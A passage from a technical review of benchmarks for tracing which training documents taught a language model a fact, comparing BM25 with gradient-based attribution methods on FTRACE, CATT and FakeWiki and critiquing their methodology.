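The annotations also help BM25. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ____", where the answer is "piano", one sentence marked as correct says that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a prize-winning fantasia for piano. It doesn't say that he played the instrument. BM25 finds this sentence easily because it contains both "Kenneth Leighton" and "piano", and the benchmark counts that as a success whether or not the model learned the fact from it. Removal experiments on FTRACE-TREX suggest that the model depends largely on other examples.

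### When the model already knew the fact

Saturation is a problem for TracIn because the method estimates how much training on an example lowered the query's loss. Suppose mT5 already gave "BBC" a probability of 99 percent before fine-tuning. The loss was then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so fine-tuning could lower it by no more than that. With a starting probability of 10 percent, fine-tuning could have lowered the loss by up to 2.3. Normalising the gradients doesn't solve the problem, because it scales a tiny gradient up to unit length without changing its direction, which may be mostly noise.

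The benchmark counts the resulting low scores as mistakes even if the model learned nothing from the new sentences. The fourth step of the recipe is meant to exclude such facts.

Akyürek and colleagues' measurements give little support to their claim that saturation is an important reason for TracIn's poor results. If saturation were the main problem, TracIn using versions of the model saved during fine-tuning should do better on facts learned in fine-tuning than on facts learned in pretraining. Instead, it scored 48.56 on the fine-tuning facts and 64.18 on the pretraining facts. They caution that the pretraining facts have 2.5 times as many supporting examples, which makes it easier to rank a supporting example first.

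That could explain the difference between the two columns, but it doesn't explain the difference within the second column. For facts the model knew before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning versions should have carried almost no signal, yet they scored 64.18 and the pretraining versions scored 54.45. The first version of the paper claimed that TracIn did much better on newly learned facts, but the scores it reported were nearly identical, at 29.49 and 29.16.

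Saturation can also occur during fine-tuning. The first saved version came after 5,000 steps, and by then the model may already have learned many of the new facts. This would help explain why TracIn did so badly on those facts when it used versions saved during fine-tuning. Saturation is a real effect, but FTRACE-TREX doesn't show how much of TracIn's deficit it explains.

### Results on invented facts

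FTRACE-SYNTH uses made-up entities so that a model can't already know facts about them. Each entity has four written forms, for example "entity-2686", "2686-entity", "entity-MMDCLXXXVI" and "MMDCLXXXVI-entity". Each relation has two phrasings, for example that an entity "was awarded the" prize or that the prize was "given to" the entity. A typical training example joins two unrelated statements of this kind with a comma and has a blank in each.

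TracIn had a mean reciprocal rank of 100.00, meaning it ranked a supporting example first for every query. BM25 scored 87.69. The difference was larger across the top ten examples, where 99.50 percent of TracIn's supported the fact, compared with 52.02 percent of BM25's.

For one query about a prize "given to entity-2686", TracIn retrieved an example that used the Roman-numeral form of the name. BM25 treats the two forms as unrelated words.

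Recall@10 was low for every method because it counts only the top ten results. Akyürek and colleagues report 62 supporting examples per query, which limits the score to 16 percent. Their precision and recall figures imply about 124 examples per query, which would lower the limit to 8 percent. Precision is therefore the more useful measure here.

### Later tests of the real facts

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, repeated the test on real facts with newer models. They chose 285 facts with ten supporting examples each and added 5,000 irrelevant examples, for a training set of 6,708. (Many examples must therefore support more than one fact.) Pythia and Llama predict the next word and don't fill in blanks, so the researchers put each example after an instruction to complete the sentence. These are the results for two models of about a billion parameters:

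| Method | Pythia-1B, Recall@50 | Pythia-1B, mean reciprocal rank | Llama-3.2-1B, Recall@50 | Llama-3.2-1B, mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.797 |
| Representation similarity | 0.120 | 0.231 | 0.450 | 0.547 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.226 | 0.350 | 0.129 | 0.265 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.273 | 0.165 | 0.317 |
| EK-FAC | 0.132 | 0.197 | 0.087 | 0.083 |

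LESS is a gradient-based method designed for selecting fine-tuning data. BM25 led by a wide margin on both models, so its win in 2022 was not specific to mT5 or TracIn. Jiao and colleagues attribute BM25's lead to the benchmark, where supporting examples often resemble the query so closely in wording and meaning that simple methods find them. They built a separate task with deliberately corrupted facts to reduce this overlap. Saturation may have contributed too, since both models had probably seen many of these facts before fine-tuning.

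Yu and colleagues ranked all 1.56 million FTRACE-TREX examples with a smaller mT5. They used 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. These facts had 11,522 supporting examples in total, and each method selected that many examples. BM25's selection contained on average 76 percent of a fact's supporting examples, while those of the gradient-based methods contained between 8 and 28 percent. This confirms what the upper bound implied about the full collection and shows that BM25 still outperforms the gradient-based methods when the test excludes facts the model could already answer.

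A different approach is to have another language model read the candidates. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) groups the training examples by topic and uses GPT-4 to label each group with keywords. For each query, it finds the groups with matching keywords and uses GPT-4 to pick out the examples in them that support the fact.

On 100 FTRACE-TREX queries with a shared pool of 10,000 examples, FASTTRACK had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Like BM25, FASTTRACK doesn't use the model that learned the fact, so its results are not evidence that the examples it finds influenced that model.

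TracIn's very low score probably reflects the format of the examples as well as its ability to trace facts. Chen and colleagues count a sentence as correct whichever entity is blanked out, but an example's gradient depends on the words the model has to predict. If the model has to predict "BBC" in the query and "Mishal Husain" in the training example, the two gradients may be almost unrelated even though both texts state the same fact.

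### Whether varied wording caused the reversal

The two halves of FTRACE differ in at least five ways:

| | FTRACE-TREX | FTRACE-SYNTH |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | real; the main results use those the model failed before fine-tuning | invented |
| Names | real, 1.32 written forms on average | numbered, four written forms |
| Relations | free prose | two fixed phrasings |
| Training examples | Wikipedia sentences with about three facts each | short statements joined together |
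| Labels | annotations of existing text | known from how the researchers generated the text |

BM25's mean reciprocal rank was about ten points higher on the invented facts, so varied wording did not cause the reversal by defeating word search. TracIn overtook BM25 because it improved even more, from 62.38 at best to 100.00. Giving an entity four names makes matching harder, so it can hardly explain TracIn's perfect score. Some other difference must have helped TracIn, such as the novelty of the facts or the short, uniform examples.

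The extra names probably lowered BM25's precision, because a rare real name can dominate the score. BM25 gives each word a weight of log((N + 1)/Nₜ), where N is the number of training examples and Nₜ is the number that contain the word. If 50 of the 1.56 million TREx examples contained "Leighton", its weight would be about 10.3, compared with 4.4 for a word found in 20,000 examples.

In FTRACE-SYNTH, the BM25 implementation splits text at spaces, so the four forms of a name count as four different words. If the forms are equally common and chosen independently, only one in sixteen supporting examples contains both entities in the forms used in the query and its answer, and nine in sixteen contain neither entity in those forms. BM25 can therefore easily find one good source but will miss most of the others, which fits its high reciprocal rank and low precision.

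FTRACE-SYNTH also doesn't test held-out wording. One query reads "MMMDLXXVI-entity's diplomacy with ____", and a supporting training example begins with the same words, although the answer is in a different form. Some of TracIn's success may come from these shared phrases. The result shows that TracIn can find the sources of new facts under favourable conditions, but doesn't show that it can do so when the query uses phrasing the model never saw.

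Other experiments have changed fewer things at once. Chen and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to reword the queries in FTRACE-TREX and left the facts and training examples unchanged. The share of queries for which BM25's first result was correct fell from 83 to 62 percent, and its precision in the top ten fell from 66 to 48 percent. Rewording alone did not put TracIn ahead of BM25, since TracIn's first result was correct for only 19 percent of queries even with the original wording.

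BM25 still beat the standard gradient-based methods when the facts were new, on the invented functions of Yu and colleagues, each of which has a single name. The closest missing experiment is a version of FTRACE-SYNTH in which every entity has a single name. If BM25's precision rose to TracIn's level, the varied names would explain why BM25 does worse on the original. If TracIn still scored 100, its success would have to come from something other than the varied names.

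## Changing one property of the planted data at a time

The two halves of FTRACE differ in too many ways for a comparison to reveal why a method succeeds on one and fails on the other. Comparing separate benchmarks has the same problem. Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on all of their tasks, and that scores were sensitive to task design. Yu and colleagues therefore built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), a set of planted datasets that share one design but differ in the number of documents per fact, the number of facts, or whether they contain lexical distractors.

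The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on each dataset three times, with the documents in a different order each time. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them. The datasets are nested, so the version with ten documents per fact contains every document from the version with five.

### Invented functions

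In the first task, each fact is a function that returns the same value for every input number. For example, f2 always returns v2, where both names are new tokens in the model's vocabulary. The main experiments plant 50 functions, with 1 to 50 documents each.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every document in a separate request. Each request specified four inputs to demonstrate and one of seven genres:

- a technical reference page
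- a practical guide for developers
- an annotated test file
- a beginner's tutorial
- a mathematical treatment
- a transcript of an interactive session
- a cheat sheet

The seven genres rotate, so the first seven documents about a function include one of each. Each document had to present the fact in at least two forms, such as a sentence and a table, in 109 to 170 words. A program rejected documents that gave a wrong value, left out the function's name or contained the phrase "the output of". It also rejected any that used an input between 1 and 100, because the queries use those numbers.

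A query reads "The output of f2(67) is", and the correct answer is v2. The phrasing and the input are both new to the model, but the function's name is the same as in the documents, which matters a lot.

A second version of the task adds one distractor for every supporting document. A distractor is a single line such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", where g2 is another invented function that no query asks about. Its input comes from the same range as the queries' inputs, and it ends in the correct answer.

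### Invented sorting rules

In the second task, each fact is a rule that sends items to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For example, a piece of luggage may be torn, locked or heavy, and may have a red strap, but only the strap determines its queue. Luggage with a red strap goes to Birch, and all other luggage goes to Cedar. Each of the 50 rules covers a different category of object and has its own property words.

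Four yes-or-no properties allow 16 combinations. Eight of them appear as worked cases in every document about the rule, and the queries use the other eight. One query asks which queue a torn, heavy, unlocked valise with a red strap should go to. No training document contains the word "valise".

Claude also wrote 28 paraphrases of each rule, from terse notes to careful policy paragraphs. A second request listed the paraphrases and asked where an item with the deciding property would go under each one. A program discarded any paraphrase that produced a wrong or unclear answer, failed to name both queues, or contained a reserved word. It then assembled each document from a title, the eight cases in shuffled order, one paraphrase and some standard sentences. These documents vary less than the ones about functions because they all contain the same eight cases and, at fifty documents per rule,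 some paraphrases must repeat.

The models learned the functions easily. They answered 89 percent of test questions correctly with one document per function and 100 percent with five or more. With distractors, average accuracy ranged from 78 to 99 percent.

The rules were harder to learn. Accuracy rose from 69 percent with three documents per rule to 96 percent with fifty, where guessing would give 50 percent. A model could also get half the answers right by sending all luggage to Cedar, so Yu and colleagues measured how selectively it responds to the deciding property:

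S = P(answer changes | deciding property changes) − P(answer changes | another property changes)

S is 1 for a model that applies the rule and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. It rose from 0.39 with three documents per rule to 0.90 with fifty, so when there are few documents, many of the queries are about rules the model has not properly learned.

### From one document per fact to fifty

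These are the Recall@N scores for the functions without distractors. A random ranking would score 0.02 in every column.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
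| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient product without the Hessian | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that redundancy consistently makes attribution worse. The table supports this for TRAK and EK-FAC, the two methods that worked well with a single document. The plain gradient product and TracIn did slightly better with fifty documents than with one, though their scores were low throughout.

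TRAK's formula suggests one reason for its decline. Suppose N supporting documents had identical gradients of length 1, each with similarity c to the query and no similarity to documents outside the group. TRAK would give each a score of about c/N, so they would split the credit that a single document would have received. If c is 0.5, the score per document falls from 0.5 with one document to 0.01 with fifty.

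Random compression also gives unrelated documents small accidental similarities to the query. These are typically about 1/√k when the method keeps k numbers per gradient, or 0.016 for k = 4,000 and 0.003 for k = 126,976. At fifty documents, a score of 0.01 would be below this noise level for the smaller k but well above it for the larger. Real documents are not identical, so this is a rough model, but it fits the large gap between the two TRAK rows. Much of TRAK's collapse seems to come from compressing the gradients too far.

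Dividing the credit is also reasonable if the aim is to estimate the effect of removing one document, because the other 49 would remain. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes how two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one, so summing their scores counts that effect twice. Recall@N rewards a method for giving every copy full credit, so a fall in recall as redundancy grows doesn't prove that the method has misjudged influence.

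Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about redundancy. First, Yu and colleagues computed TRAK's scores from one model at a time, so CATT tests TRAK without the averaging used in the original method. *TRAK* (2023) averages over models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to handle duplicated examples.

The second is the training schedule. Every run lasted about 1,000 steps of ten documents each, however many documents there were. With one document per function, the model read each document 200 times, and with fifty it read each one four times. This keeps the number of exposures to each fact roughly constant, but both the number of documents per function and the number of times the model reads each one change between the columns of the table. A document read 200 times may be easier to trace than one read four times, even without any redundancy.

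The number of facts mattered less for most methods, but EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100, with ten documents per function.

### Documents that copy the query

Adding distractors made almost every method fail. These scores are averages over the five levels of redundancy:

| Method | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, narrow compression | 0.36 | 0.00 |
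| TRAK, wide compression | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Representation similarity | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Part of the explanation is probably that these methods treat similar wording as evidence, but the distractors differ from the supporting documents in two other ways.

The models fit the distractors less well than the supporting documents, which they had nearly memorised. TRAK multiplies each document's score by 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average probability that the model gives to the document's tokens. This weight was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the supporting documents and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. The distractors' weights were around twenty times as large, which was enough to put a distractor first for every query. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on Wikipedia sentences with an 8-billion-parameter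 model, the weights ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 and made little difference. This failure may therefore be specific to models that have memorised a small training set.

The distractors are also much shorter than the supporting documents, at about 12 tokens versus roughly 250. Most of the methods average over a document's tokens, so one token that matches the query well raises a distractor's score about twenty times as much as it raises a supporting document's.

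Yu and colleagues also summed the token scores without dividing by length. EK-FAC's recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.44, while its recall without distractors stayed at 0.59. So most of the drop in EK-FAC's recall came from the distractors being short. Distractors of the same length as the supporting documents would be a better test of wording. Summing can cause the opposite problem. When Chang and colleagues summed over tokens without normalising the gradients, long irrelevant passages often ranked highly.

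Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that form strongly affects gradients in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data, and compared the gradients of the resulting datasets. Different benchmarks with the same kind of answer had an average cosine similarity near 0.4 after a correction for noise, while the same benchmark with different kinds of answer had a similarity near 0. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from the earliest pretraining checkpoints onwards.

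These are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether a gradient contains information about an individual fact. Two datasets of 64 questions each give 4,096 pairs, and at most 64 of those pair a question with itself, so similarity within those few pairs would barely change the average. CATT is a better test for information about individual facts, because it measures whether a method can find the documents about one function among all the others.

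The distractors may not all be irrelevant, either. The line about g2 trains the model to produce v2 after the exact wording used in the query about f2, so it might raise the probability of the correct answer. Models trained without any distractors were more accurate, so the distractors did not help overall. But for the query about f2, only the g2 distractors favour the right answer, since those about the other 49 functions favour wrong ones. Removing only the g2 distractors and retraining would show whether a method that ranks them highly for this query has made a mistake.

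### Why confident tokens disappear from the score

Yu and colleagues next looked at the scores of individual tokens within a document. To explain these scores, they compared the usual training loss, cross-entropy, with the negative log-odds. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, cross-entropy is −ln p and the negative log-odds is −ln(p/(1 − p)).

The gradient of each loss is its derivative with respect to p, multiplied by the gradient of p:

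∇L(cross-entropy) = −(1/p) ∇p

∇L(log-odds) = −(1/p + 1/(1 − p)) ∇p = −1/(p(1 − p)) ∇p

Comparing the two lines gives

∇L(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) ∇L(log-odds)

The gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. At p = 0.5 it is half the size of the log-odds gradient, and at p = 0.99 it is a hundredth.

This is the saturation problem from FTRACE at the level of single tokens. After many training passes, the model assigns a probability near 1 to the token that states the fact, so that token has almost no gradient. The small gradient correctly predicts the effect of one more training step, but it is a poor guide to where the model learned the fact.

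The log-odds gradient does not vanish in this way. Yu and colleagues took it with respect to the raw scores the model gives every possible next token. Its entry is −1 for the correct token and a positive number rᵢ for each other token, and the rᵢ add up to 1. Its length is √(1 + Σrᵢ²), which lies between 1 and √2 whatever the value of p. They point out that this doesn't guarantee a large gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which also depends on how the parameters affect those scores.

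TRAK already uses log-odds because they turn the problem into a form of logistic regression, which has a known formula for the effect of leaving out one example. The factor 1 − p̄ then converts the result back towards cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues left out that factor and applied the log-odds to each token separately in every gradient-based method they tested.

Chang and colleagues had reported the opposite, that ordinary loss gradients work better than TRAK's. They attributed this partly to TRAK applying its correction to a whole example at once. A single correction for a passage cannot raise the weight of one confident token relative to the others, so the two findings may be compatible.

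### Scoring only the strongest tokens

The token that states a fact is usually one of many in a document, and the rest add noise, which Yu and colleagues call dilution. To measure it, they split each document's score into one contribution per token, using the method from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A token's contribution is not the same as the effect of deleting that token, because the model's activations at any position also reflect earlier words.

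The Port Velmora example shows how dilution works. Suppose that the council minutes are 200 tokens long and that the model predicts "Tarnquist" in them with a probability of 0.99. Let that token contribute 1 to the log-odds score. The model predicts each of the other 199 tokens with a probability of 0.5, and each contributes either +0.05 or −0.05 at random. An unrelated document of 200 tokens contains only such random contributions. Under cross-entropy, the contribution of "Tarnquist" shrinks to 0.01 and each of the others to 0.025. The totals are:

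| Loss | Tokens counted | Council minutes | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | all 200 | 0.01, give or take 0.35 | 0, give or take 0.35 |
| Cross-entropy | ten highest | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log-odds | all 200 | 1, give or take 0.71 | 0, give or take 0.71 |
| Log-odds | ten highest | 1.45 | 0.50 |

Selecting the ten highest tokens doesn't help under cross-entropy, because "Tarnquist" isn't among them. With log-odds, its contribution is large enough to be selected, and the selection then removes most of the noise.

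Yu and colleagues tested the same four combinations. These scores are averages over different numbers of documents per fact:

| Method and task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient product, functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
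| Gradient product, sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, functions with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, sorting rules | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

For the functions without distractors, changing the loss was enough. With distractors, selecting the top ten tokens also mattered, because averaging ten tokens from every document removes the advantage of short documents. Across all three tasks, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (plain gradient product) percentage points. EK-FAC did well with the top ten tokens even under cross-entropy, so saturation alone doesn't explain its poor original scores.

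TrackStar still scored only 0.13 with distractors. It divides each document's score by the overall size of that document's gradient, and Yu and colleagues suspect this favours short documents, though they have not checked.

Other small numbers of tokens also worked in place of ten, but someone using the method on real data would have no known sources for tuning the number. In retraining tests on FTRACE-TREX, using the log-odds helped again, but selecting the top ten tokens made little difference.

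### What the improved scores pick out

For the functions without distractors, the answer token appeared among a document's ten highest tokens 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance when the log-odds were used. No other type of token stood out. This is encouraging, since the answer token is where a document states the value.

It also suggests that a method could easily succeed at this task by looking for v2, without connecting it to f2. Every function has its own value, so without distractors any document containing v2 supports the fact about f2. The distractors make this harder because they contain v2 too, but each contains it only once, while a supporting document usually repeats it in sentences, tables and code. Counting how often v2 appears might therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly. A baseline that only counts v2 would show how much of the improvement comes from recognising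 the answer.

This shortcut doesn't work for the sorting rules, because "Cedar" and "Birch" appear in the documents for all 50 rules. To succeed, a method has to connect the answer with a particular kind of object and its deciding property. The repair did move the scores towards the right tokens. In one document about the queried rule, the names of items scored highest under cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Switching to log-odds moved the highest scores to the names of the queues and raised the document to 12th.

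Even so, the best average recall by a gradient-based method was EK-FAC's 0.55, and no other exceeded 0.35. EK-FAC's score fell from 0.87 with five documents per rule to 0.20 with thirty, then rose to 0.41 with fifty, while TracIn's rose from 0.18 with five to 0.44 with fifty. Yu and colleagues found that this task worked better with more than ten tokens and concluded that the evidence is spread over more of each document. That may be right, but the lack of a distinctive answer could also explain much of the difference.

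### The names that survive rewording

BM25 scored 1.00 on the functions and the rules, and 0.96 with distractors. For the functions, it relies on the names, which the rewording leaves unchanged. With ten documents for each of 50 functions, f2 appears in 10 of the 500 documents. The simple formula used earlier for FTRACE gives f2 a weight of ln(501/10), or about 3.9, while a word in every document has a weight of 0.002. BM25 therefore ranks the ten documents about f2 first, regardless of genre.

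The sorting rules have the same weakness. The noun "valise" is new, but the property words "torn", "heavy" and "red strap" are repeated, and no other rule uses them. Those four words are more than enough to identify the right documents.

CATT varies the sentences but keeps their most informative words. Its queries test whether the model learned more than a string of words, but not whether an attribution method can find a source that shares no distinctive words with the query. Yu and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations and call for datasets in which shared words don't reliably identify the source.

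This would be easier to fix for the rules than for the functions. Yu and colleagues had reserved synonyms that appear in none of the training documents, such as "ripped" for "torn", but the query about the valise uses "torn". A version with the synonyms would rely on word meanings that the model knew before fine-tuning.

An invented name like f2 has no synonyms, so the researcher would have to teach the model a second name for the function, as FTRACE-SYNTH does with its numbered entities, or write a document that introduces the alias. The model would need that document to answer the query, even though the document does not contain the function's value. The researcher would have to decide whether to count it as a source.

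BM25's success shows that the documents contain enough information to identify the source, which makes the original scores of the gradient-based methods look worse. Its success is not evidence about what the model learned.

### The cost of planting the facts

Fine-tuning damaged the models. Yu and colleagues gave one model per task the full MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, using versions trained on ten documents per fact:

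| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before fine-tuning | 49.5% | |
| After learning the sorting rules | 33.9% | −15.5 points |
| After learning the functions | 31.5% | −18.0 points |
| After learning the functions with distractors | 19.7% | −29.8 points |

All the models stayed above the 11.1 percent expected from guessing and almost always gave valid answer letters, so they had lost knowledge, not just the ability to follow the exam's format. Models with one document per function were probably more damaged. With distractors, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on a small sample of ordinary English was 188 times that of the original model.

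This matters for the main result because the log-odds restore the tokens a model is confident about, and training repeatedly on a small dataset makes a model very confident about its documents. In ordinary pretraining, a model may see a document only once or twice. It will then be less certain of most tokens, so changing the loss may help less.

The attribution methods also covered only part of what the model had learned. For the functions, fine-tuning changed both the LoRA matrices and the vectors that represent the new tokens, but the methods computed gradients only for the LoRA matrices. If the model stored some of the connection between f2 and v2 in the vectors, no gradient-based score could reflect a document's contribution to that part.

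Every answer in CATT is a single token, so each query has only one probability and one gradient to compute. "Tarnquist" would probably be several tokens in a real model. After the first token, the rest may be easy to predict from spelling alone, so a score that treats all the tokens equally would give much of its weight to ones that carry little information about the lighthouse.

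## Tracing planted articles from reworded questions

In CATT, a word search could find the right documents by the name of an invented function, however much the surrounding phrasing changed. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to weaken that kind of clue in a test that plants whole encyclopedia articles. Their dataset, FakeWiki, has 3,537 articles about invented people, places, events and technical concepts. An attribution method receives a model's answer to a question about one of them, often with the question, and ranks the candidate documents by how likely they are to support the answer.

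### Articles and anti-documents

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 wrote the articles, in up to 500 words each. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates and used a language model to discard any title that seemed to name something real. For each remaining article, they generated five questions of at most 20 words, with answers of at most five. They then had language models write further versions of each article. If Port Velmora had an article in FakeWiki and one question asked who designed its lighthouse, these would be:

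- a paraphrase, which gives the same facts in different words
- a retro-generated document, which starts from the questions and answers instead of the article. It covers an unrelated topic, such as beekeeping, and puts each answer somewhere inconspicuous, so "Tarnquist" might turn up in a footnote
- an anti-document, which keeps the article's topic, style and most of its wording but deletes or changes the answers. It might describe the lighthouse at length and name a different architect

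Anti-documents are harder to reject than CATT's lexical distractors, because they are about the same subject as the question.

Li and colleagues then trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, further on the plain text of the articles and their variants (continued pretraining). The models went through this text three times without seeing the questions. The researchers then asked each model every question in five forms: plain, disguised (with many words replaced by unrelated ones), framed as coming from a particular persona, padded with irrelevant text, and indirect.

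Recall@10 here is the share of answers for which at least one of three versions of the right article (the original, the paraphrase or the retro-generated document) ranks in the top ten. The anti-document is also a candidate but never counts as correct.

### Two ways to rank the articles

All eleven baselines compare texts. Most use an embedding model such as SBERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some compare documents with the answer alone, and others with the question and answer together.

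The first new method, ScoringModel, is a small neural network trained on labelled pairs of answers and articles. Its input is either the target model's activations, an SBERT embedding of the text, or both. It turns the answer r and the document D into vectors and scores the pair by their cosine similarity divided by 0.05. The training loss for one answer is

L = −log [ exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D⁻)) ]

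where D⁺ is an acceptable document and the sum runs over wrong ones, including anti-documents. Suppose the right article has a cosine of 0.8 with the answer and its anti-document has 0.7. The scores are 16 and 14, so the article gets e² or about 7.4 times the weight of the anti-document, and the loss is 0.13 if there are no other candidates. Li and colleagues trained this network on answers to plain questions about four-fifths of the articles and tested it on the rest.

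The second method, SteerFuse, needs no labelled pairs. It estimates whether pushing the model's activations towards those produced by reading a document would make the answer more likely. If hᵢ is the activation just before the i-th answer token, v(D) is the average activation while the model reads D, and α is the size of the push, the gain in log-probability is roughly

α Σᵢ gᵢᵀ (v(D) − hᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to hᵢ. The term containing hᵢ is the same for every document, so only gᵢᵀv(D) affects the ranking. In the final layer, gᵢ is the output layer's row of weights for the answer token minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' rows. SteerFuse drops the average to save computation, ranks documents by the cosine between v(D) and the sum of the answer tokens' rows, and combines the result with SBERT's score.

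This calculation concerns what would happen now if the model's activations resembled those for the document. A document the model never trained on also has a v(D) and could score just as highly.

### Results for each type of question

These are the Recall@10 scores, in percent, averaged over the nine models. Li and colleagues chose the best baseline separately for each model and question type.

| Question type | Best search baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
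|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Disguised | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Persona | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Padded | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Mean | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the best baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. Three of its four losses were on disguised questions, where the answer alone can identify the article better than the question can. For Qwen2.5-7B, SBERT found the right article for 59.2 percent of disguised questions when it used only the answer, but for 18.3 percent when it also used the question. For plain questions, it found the right article 7.3 percent of the time with only the answer and 70.9 percent with both. The difference is probably because the model gave bare answers to plain questions and longer answers with more names to disguised ones.

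Activations helped most on disguised questions, where ScoringModel's recall was more than three times as high with activations as with text embeddings. This is the best evidence in *DataDignity* that activations contain useful information that a text embedding misses. It isn't evidence that the information comes from training on FakeWiki, because Li and colleagues did not test activations from a model never trained on the articles.

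### A problem with the comparison

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline scores are hard to reconcile with the other results. Given the question and answer, SBERT found the right article for 61 to 77 percent of plain questions for five of the models, but only 29 to 41 percent for the other four (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B).

Li and colleagues most likely ran or scored the SBERT baseline differently for the last four models. SteerFuse was 29 to 37 points better than SBERT on those models, but at most 1.2 points better on the first five. Yet they report that combining SteerFuse's two scores gained only 2 points on average over the better of them, and that about 96 percent of the benefit came from SBERT. Long or poor answers could also cause a drop like this, but they should have hurt SteerFuse too, since it relies heavily on SBERT's score for the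 same question and answer.

On only the other five models, the best baseline averages 44.5 over all question types, SteerFuse 40.9 and ScoringModel 52.0. ScoringModel's lead over the best baseline is then 7.5 points, about half the published 14.9, and SteerFuse does worse than the best baseline.

The problem also affects the claim that larger models' sources are easier to trace. On the reworded questions, ScoringModel improved by an average of 20.7 points for the four models with doubtful baselines and 7.3 points for the other five. It improved by only 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which is about as large as those four.

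The two baselines that compare wording directly use MinHash, which estimates what fraction of the short word sequences in two texts appear in both. By that measure, a five-word answer has almost no overlap with a 500-word article, even if the article contains it word for word. MinHash's scores of 0.0 to 0.5 percent are therefore weak evidence of how well a proper word search such as BM25 would do. The comparison includes neither BM25 nor any gradient-based methods.

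### Whether the answers come from the articles

Li and colleagues don't describe any step for removing wrong answers or report how often the models answered correctly. Some models may have learned few of the facts from three passes through the text. If a model answers "Lind" when asked about the lighthouse, an attribution method still gets credit on the benchmark for finding the article containing "Tarnquist".

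The anti-documents make this worse. The models appear to have been trained on them, and some replace the correct answer with a false one. If "Lind" came from the anti-document, that document is the real source, but the benchmark would count attributing the answer to it as a mistake.

ScoringModel's results on plain questions suggest that the models' answers hardly affect its score. Its recall was between 76.5 and 78.2 percent for every model, from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion, although models that differ so much in size probably did not learn the articles equally well. The questions were the same for every model, and the text of the question and answer was the most useful input for plain questions. ScoringModel may therefore be matching questions to articles largely regardless of what the model learned.

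A simple control would be to ask the original models the same questions before training on FakeWiki, then rank the articles for those answers. If recall stayed near 77 percent, it could not be measuring where a model learned something. Li and colleagues report no such control. They also did not remove articles to see whether the answers changed, and they caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer.

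The low recall on indirect questions is ambiguous for the same reason. The rankers may have failed to find the sources of correct answers, or the models may have failed to interpret the questions. The share of correct answers for each question type would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why Recall@10 barely tests the anti-documents

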